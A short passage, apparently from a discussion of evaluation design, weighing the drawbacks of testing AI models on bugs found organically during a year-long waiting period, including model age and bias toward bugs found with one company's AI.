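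A drawback of the waiting period is that every model in the experiment would be about a year old when tested. The organic bugs would also include only those that someone found during the year. If most of the finders used one company's AI models, the list would favor that company's models, so the researchers should report results separately for bugs that people found without AI. Bugs that everyone missed would still be absent from the list, and those may differ most from anything a tester would think to plant.
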